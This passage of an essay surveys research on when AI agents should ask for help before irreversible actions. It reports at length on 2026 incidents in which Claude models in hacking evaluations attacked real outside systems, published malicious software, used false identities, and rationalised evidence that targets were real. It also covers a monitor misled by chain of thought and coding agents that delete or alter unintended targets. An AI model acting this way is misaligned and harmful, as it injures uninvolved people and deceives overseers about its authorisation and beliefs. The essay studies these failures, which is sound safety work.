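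Their first result is that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls towards zero, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. If each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

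The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The problem must also allow *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, if s is the present situation and s′ an earlier one,

|safety of the mentor's action for s − safety of the mentor's action for s′| ≤ K × distance between s and s′

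Both actions are evaluated in s, and K is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot. If the cancer risk jumped at 3 mm, the distance function would have to give a large value for those two spots.

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which predicts the mentor's action and learns from occasional random questions. Before following a prediction, the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If that situation is close enough, the agent follows the prediction. Otherwise, it asks for help. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk of each one. If the agent makes 50 mistakes, K is 1 and the distance is never more than 0.0001, the mistakes add at most 50 × 0.0001,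 or 0.5 per cent, to the total risk.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

An agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid catastrophe while earning nearly as much reward as its mentor. Their proof uses three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

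1. They start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and learns the right answer every time. It becomes an algorithm that learns only from randomly timed questions.
2. Adding the distance check turns this into an agent that avoids catastrophe.
3. The same agent, without any changes, earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in a world with traps.

The third step works because the agent never observes its payoffs. Its safety guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that allows local generalization, including ones based on the probability of reaching particular states. The agent must therefore reach good states almost as often as a mentor who started from the same place and chose every action. If the agent falls into a trap, the resulting loss counts as regret.

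Over T steps, with n dimensions to describe a situation, both total regret and the number of questions grow at most roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Because the exponent is below 1, the average regret and the share of steps with a question both approach zero, but the totals can still grow without limit. With n = 1 and ignoring constants, the formula gives 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps and a million in 100 million steps, so the share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If the mentor would have earned 1 at every step, an average regret of 0.01 could mean that the learner has a 1 per cent chance of falling into a trap at the first step and earning nothing afterwards.

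The designer also has to choose the distance threshold based on the planned number of steps, T, and a longer deployment needs a stricter threshold. The guarantee therefore improves when the designer plans for more steps, but the agent doesn't become safer just by running longer. Restarting with longer and longer plans, a standard technique, can remove the need to know T in advance.

The dimension matters because the agent needs examples near every situation it might meet. Dividing a line of length 1 into pieces of length 0.1 gives 10 pieces, but dividing a ten-dimensional cube in the same way gives 10 billion. The table ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

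| Dimensions | Limit on the share of steps with a question, after a million steps | How many times longer the run must be to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 |
| 2 | 10% | 64 |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 |
| 10 | 53% | About 4 million |
| 100 | 93% | About 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions if each pixel counts separately, so the theorem gives almost no practical guarantee for an agent that compares raw images. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and that starting the agent with existing data could significantly reduce the number of questions it asks.

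### Agents that asked too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested asking for help in the game CoinRun, where agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and another with the coin in random places. The second agent acted as the mentor, supplying one action whenever the first asked. They ran each method on 1,000 levels with moved coins and compared success at different rates of asking.

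The first five methods had the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure which action to take, for example when its most probable action had an unusually low probability. All five did better than an agent without help, even when they asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

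The researchers then tried an anomaly detector that measured how far an observation was from the training observations. It barely improved on the first five methods when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels, but it did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. Yet asking for help at random times did about as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than the first five methods. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions help because many come early in the level, before the agent has passed the coin.

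Two controllers, trained directly on the levels with moved coins to see how much better an agent could do, far outperformed all the other methods and even the mentor playing alone. A designer usually couldn't train a controller this way before deployment.

| What the controller saw | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

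The second controller had learned to ask for help near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's internal features apparently contained no information about the coin, because the agent had never needed any. If so, no method that relies only on those features can detect that the coin has moved.

Later work suggests that the difficulty extends beyond this game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent never interacted with its expert during training. After training, it could hand control to the expert and take it back, and each step under the expert's control reduced its score.

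No method for deciding when to ask for help was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several. A simulation in which the trained agent played the expert and a less trained copy played the agent that needed help worked fairly well for choosing that probability without the real expert. In 10 environments, a controller trained in the real test conditions did substantially better than the simple rules for asking, so the rules seem to be the main limitation. In 15 environments, controllers that saw raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

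These experts were trained agents or programmed rules, always available and not subject to fatigue. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may not capture the variability and biases of human ones.

### When the mentor is wrong, busy or misled

Suppose that the person who answers the maintenance program is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The expected value of asking and following the answer is then

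0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × L − 1 = 8.4 − 0.0005L

When L is above about 16,800, the program should hold without asking. The worse the catastrophe, the more reliable the mentor has to be for their permission to be worth having.

Several of the theorems measure the agent against its mentor, so they don't address the mentor's own mistakes. If the mentor would wipe the hospital's disk, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) develops an alternative in which the learner pays for an expert's answer but can learn to correct it. Part of its regret bound depends on how many answers the learner buys, not on the total number of rounds. Like other regret bounds, it allows a few serious errors.

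The mentor also needs evidence that the agent lacks. If an engineer looks only at the files the program has already examined, and those files are equally probable under A and B, the engineer's answer can reflect only the engineer's prior. An inventory of the hospital's backups would be far more useful than those files. Similarly, the evaluators who thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball would have given the same wrong answer if the robot had asked them.

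Even a good mentor may not be available in time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis met many dark traffic signals at once. The cars are designed to treat these as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software, because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile phone networks. Such an outage might therefore cut cars off from their remote helpers altogether.

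A low average rate of asking doesn't prevent such surges, because one event can make everything unfamiliar to every agent at once. Suppose operators can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receive 5. If an emergency raises this to 50, then after an hour 2,400 requests are waiting, which would take four hours to answer. Waiting may also be unsafe, since a car that stops until it gets an answer can block a street.

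### Familiar situations that hide a disagreement

The distance check assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. They add that the agent only needs to recognise unfamiliar situations, which they consider easier than describing every situation well.

A situation can also look familiar even when the hypotheses disagree about it. Suppose two disks are only 0.001 apart by the program's measure, but wiping one is safe and wiping the other is certain to cause a catastrophe. K must then be at least 1,000, which makes the limit on risk useless. The program would find a close match and wipe the disk without asking for help.

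A learner that asks whenever its hypotheses disagree would avoid this mistake if B is one of them. If B is missing, the hypotheses may all agree, and then only a distance check might show that something is unusual. It therefore seems sensible to ask when either the hypotheses disagree or the distance check finds something unusual, although the learner will ask more questions, and this still fails if B is missing and the disk looks ordinary.

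Asking for help at random times requires neither a list of hypotheses nor a measure of distance, but its success in CoinRun may not carry over to irreversible actions. In the game, the agent had many chances to receive help before it passed the coin. An agent that asks at random on 10 per cent of steps would have only a 10 per cent chance of asking just before it wiped the disk.

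## What do language-model agents do when a harmless and a harmful reading both fit?

Companies now use language models as *agents* for work much like the disk program's. The model proposes a command, other software runs it, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. Nobody has programmed these agents to follow a particular decision rule, so researchers have to observe their behavior to learn how they treat a possible disaster.

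In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models faced such a choice during tests of their hacking skills. In these *capture-the-flag* exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information, the flag. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A system that a model reached on the internet could be part of a simulation, in which case attacking it was harmless and might win the exercise, or it could be real, in which case the attack would harm people who had nothing to do with the test. In every incident that Anthropic disclosed, the model attacked the system it had reached.

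### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic judges them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Because their prompt ruled out internet access, the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they met were simulated. The company was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

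Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) is much more critical. In July the company had relied mainly on each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in which the models kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what a model believed from what the model said it believed. Since July it has rerun the models from chosen points with edited evidence, interrupted them with questions and examined their internal activations. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

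The September account deserves more weight because Anthropic tested the models' explanations instead of accepting them. Anthropic was investigating its own products, though, and has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate the same incidents.

### How Claude Mythos 5 read the evidence

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it took two details as proof that the scene was staged. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited, though they were genuine, and the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

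Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the history that led up to it. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent that way in its chain of thought, treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the remaining 27 per cent. So the model could recognise the signs but mostly failed to do so during the run.

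So the two hypotheses did not fit the evidence equally well for long. Suppose the prompt justified starting odds of 99 to 1 for a simulation, and each independent sign was twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven signs would bring the odds to 99 to 128, making the real internet more likely. This run lasted more than 1,800 actions.

If the test's designers had built a perfect replica of the internet, every website would look exactly as it does in reality, so nothing the model saw could count against this version of the simulation hypothesis. But such a replica would take an absurd amount of work to build, so this version should have a low prior. The incident is therefore a poor example of a case where more data couldn't help the learner. The data had come to favour "real", and the model interpreted them in a way that suited its plan and gave little weight to the harm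 it might do.

Its answers also changed as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility about 88 per cent of the time. The rate fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. When researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the average rate rose from 13 to 27 per cent, so the model's answers can't have reflected the evidence alone.

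### What changed the model's words and what changed its actions

In the resampling experiments, the model's choices changed little when its probabilities changed. Researchers edited the result that came just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, making the systems look more real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Edits that made the systems look fake also had little effect on how often it took those actions.

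An explicit one-line statement that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica, had a much larger effect. The model never continued with its original plan after reading it, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers also asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it retreated to claiming that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. The questioner pointed out that the model had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target. It replied that the 5 per cent had been a lazy hedge, lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent at most, and carried on. It had learned nothing about the target between the two answers, so it seems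 to have adjusted the probability to fit its planned action, rather than using the probability to help choose the action as a Bayesian learner would.

Part of the explanation may be momentum. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the last thing it read was a user message restricting it to the systems named in its task. It stopped 55 per cent of the time if it had taken one more turn after the message, and 40 per cent after three turns. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

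Tools for reading the model's internal activations gave weaker evidence. They found an internal signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the chain of thought referred to a simulation. These tools can produce false content, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

The model's biased argument that this was a simulation apparently also affected the judgments of one of Anthropic's monitors, another language model that reads transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in this run, but about 50 per cent when researchers removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results.

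### An internal model that checked, and Opus 4.7

Unlike Mythos 5, an internal research model with similar abilities systematically tested whether the internet was real. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It used roughly 50,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) on tests and deliberation, then wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. A separate copy of the model judged that 66 per cent of the same evidence pointed to a real system, whereas the original had judged that only 31 per cent did. In replays of the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

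This model's decision to stop had reassured Anthropic in July. In September, Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the moment when the model had recognised a real company, and the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. It always backed off when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. The original stop may therefore have been lucky, although a model with many independent chances to stop could still be likely to stop eventually.

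Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that it had found a real company. But the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target, and the model could reach it from the exercise network, so it assumed that the organisers had arranged this and went on to copy and alter users' data. Its hypotheses differed over whether it had permission, and evidence that the company was real could not settle that. The table shows how often the model acted against the company's system when Anthropic edited the transcript.

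| What the researchers added | Share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 is less worrying than Mythos 5 in one respect, because it responded to the evidence that bore on its mistake. But its reasoning raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, and when then asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

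The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system. In terms of the disk example, the designers had unintentionally removed "hold" from the list of actions. Anthropic also found that when the instructions allowed the internal research model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

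### Newer models and a possible cause in training

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

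The improvement is probably real, but the exact rates mean little because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly stated that the situation was fake in some way. In 24 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, however, it treated the computers as real and only the people it met as bots or actors.

Anthropic didn't find a single cause. One possible cause is that many of its training environments are simulations, so an unsure model may lean towards concluding that it is in one. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the ground that the website or program was fake, which it was. Those episodes would have fitted both the rule that harm doesn't matter in a simulation and the rule that harm never matters, because none of them involved a real website.

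Another candidate is Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release, which it now calls a mistake. It had trained one version partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released a version trained without those tasks because it saw weak signs that they made the model lazy, and because employees found the version without them more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

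### Telling the model that the target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, also had an incident in July, during a hacking exercise that deliberately allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which the institute tested in 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

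iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent nevertheless treated the developers it met there as part of the scenario. In August, UK AISI said that it couldn't be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. Software periodically condenses a long run into a summary, which the model then works from. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it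 directly about the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still carried out the attack in every sample the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the original plan. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent result the model had read, while the institute put its information in a long summary that also described a plan already under way. Anthropic's reminders also lost much of their effect within a few turns. If placement is the explanation, telling an agent the truth once, early in a long task, is weak protection.

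Järviniemi and colleagues also collected the arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and classed 15 types as clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human maintainer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the file should not have changed the odds. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which suggests that the errors were biased rather than random.

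Six of the seven models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behaviour. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that somebody might be testing its alignment. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be informative. A separate evaluation, summarised in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, found that GPT-6 Astra attempts unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models do.

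The chain of thought mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. In many of the other attacks, the harmful hypothesis apparently never came up.

### Guessing in ordinary maintenance work

Hacking exercises reward attacks, so they may be poor evidence of how agents behave in everyday use. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied ordinary requests to delete, restart or change parts of a software system. They mention a reported 2026 case, similar to the disk example, in which an agent working on a company's test environment deleted the company's production database and the backups.

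The benchmark has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, all with the same computer system and the same right action. The versions vary in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies its target, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. The vaguest versions use phrases such as "the old one" when several objects match.

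The researchers tested five combinations of a language model and the software that runs its commands. Averaged over all runs, the agents acted 70.9 per cent of the time when the instruction named a unique target and 59.5 per cent of the time when it was vaguest. The share of actions that were right and went no further than necessary fell much more, from 67.9 per cent with a named target to 8.6 per cent with the vaguest descriptions. With those descriptions, 75.1 per cent of actions touched something the user hadn't meant.

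Across all the instructions, agents hit a wrong target or went too far in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. Counting the runs in which they did nothing, the range was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

The amount of possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared ones, while outright refusals rose from 0.5 to 1.0 per cent. The difference was small in all five combinations. However, the comparison covered only two levels of possible damage, and agents learned about the stakes only from the wording of the request, so a more vivid warning might have had a larger effect.

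How often an agent asked a question depended mostly on the model, but also on the program it ran in. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 per cent of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 per cent with one program and 44.5 per cent with another. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs with OpenAI's Codex software but in 10.5 per cent with OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex software makes asking a more obvious option.

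The agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer. Making the intended action vaguer didn't consistently have this effect, and increasing the possible damage had hardly any. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that sees several matching objects can ask which one the user means, but an agent warned about damage has no particular question to ask. A better-designed agent could ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, even if it has no specific doubt.

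These results come from small or older models with every confirmation step switched off, so they don't predict accident rates for the best current agents under supervision. But they show that models can disregard the stakes even when their job isn't to attack.

### Can a model's internal signals tell it when to ask?

An agent could choose better when to ask questions if it could detect that its instructions leave something out, and the model's activations may already contain that information. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise questions that the model couldn't answer from the information given. They measured success by the chance that a probe scores a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

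Probes for unanswerable questions worked well on new datasets when the questions were unanswerable for the same kind of reason. A probe trained on one dataset scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another when both contained mathematical problems with a missing quantity, and 0.77 to 0.90 when both contained questions whose answer was missing from a supplied passage. Probes for questions that nobody can answer mostly failed on the mathematical problems, but the researchers couldn't establish whether models represent the two kinds separately, because the result depended on the method of analysis.

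The signal was much less useful in conversation. The researchers built 423 conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time. Probes trained on single questions performed at or below chance in the parts of the network where they had worked best, and they typically classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early. Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but a classifier that only counted words in the user's messages scored 0.91, so the probes may have detected little beyond surface features of the text.

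The researchers then made the model ask a question whenever these probes indicated that information was missing, and a simulated user answered it. Between 74 and 88 per cent of these questions came when information really was missing, compared with 54 to 58 per cent for questions asked at random times. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Gate that knows when information is missing | Prompt to restate the user's messages |
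|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 76.4% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83.7% |
| Granite | 59.8% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemma4-12B | 50.6% | 58.4% | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Ministral | 81.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

The gate significantly helped two models, hurt one and made no clear difference to the fourth. For Qwen and Granite, telling the model to restate everything the user had said before giving its final answer worked better than the gate. Even perfect detection wouldn't have changed much, because the models often made poor use of the answers they received. On single questions, the gate improved on the models' ordinary behaviour but did worse than a one-line instruction not to answer when information was missing.

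Better detection added so little partly because early mistakes hardly lowered the final score. When the gate missed a gap and the model answered too early, the model usually corrected itself once the remaining requirements arrived. An agent that wipes a disk too early can't undo the mistake. The benchmark used school mathematics, short programs and descriptions of data, so it doesn't measure how much a gate helps before an irreversible action. It also tests for information missing from the user's request, whereas Mythos 5's prompt was false.

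### How this compares with the decision rules

Nobody was available to answer questions during the exercises, so in practice the agent could only continue or stop. Let G be the value of getting the flag, H the harm done if the target is real, and p the probability that it is. Stopping is worth 0. To maximise expected value, the agent should stop when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × G. The table applies this and the other rules to the model's stated probability of 5 per cent, the lower figure it later gave, and a range of 1 to 20 per cent for an agent that can't justify a single number.

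| Rule | When the agent should stop |
|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 5% | H is more than 19 times G |
| Expected value, p = 1% | H is more than 99 times G |
| Maxmin expected utility, p from 1% to 20% | H is more than 4 times G |
| Minimax regret | H is greater than G |
| Maximin | H is greater than 0 |

G was a pass on one test question, and H included breaking into strangers' live systems. Most people would surely put the ratio of H to G above 99, in which case every rule recommends stopping, whether the probability was 5 or 1 per cent.

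It's unclear what rule, if any, the model was following. If it had given the harm no weight, the unambiguous line about a live host should have made no difference, but that line stopped the original plan completely. If it was weighing harm by probability, the realism cues should have reduced its attacks, and they didn't. To continue until it was 90 per cent sure the target was real, an agent maximising expected value would have to value the flag at nine times the harm. It seems more likely that the model's stated probabilities had little effect on its choice, and that it treated a blunt statement more like an instruction than like evidence.

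A good exercise looks realistic, so an agent that stopped at every 1 per cent doubt would be impossible to test. This is a fair defence of models that attack the machine named in the task despite some uncertainty, but a much weaker defence of those that look for other targets after that machine has failed, particularly when they could have used a working exit to report the problem.

The comparison is easier for the maintenance requests because an agent could ask a user. If the right action is worth 10 and asking subtracts 1, as in the disk example, asking first would be worth 9. With the vaguest descriptions, acting was right 8.6 per cent of the time, so it would be worth about 0.9 even if mistakes did no damage. Under all four rules, the agent should ask, but the agents acted in 59.5 per cent of runs with these descriptions.
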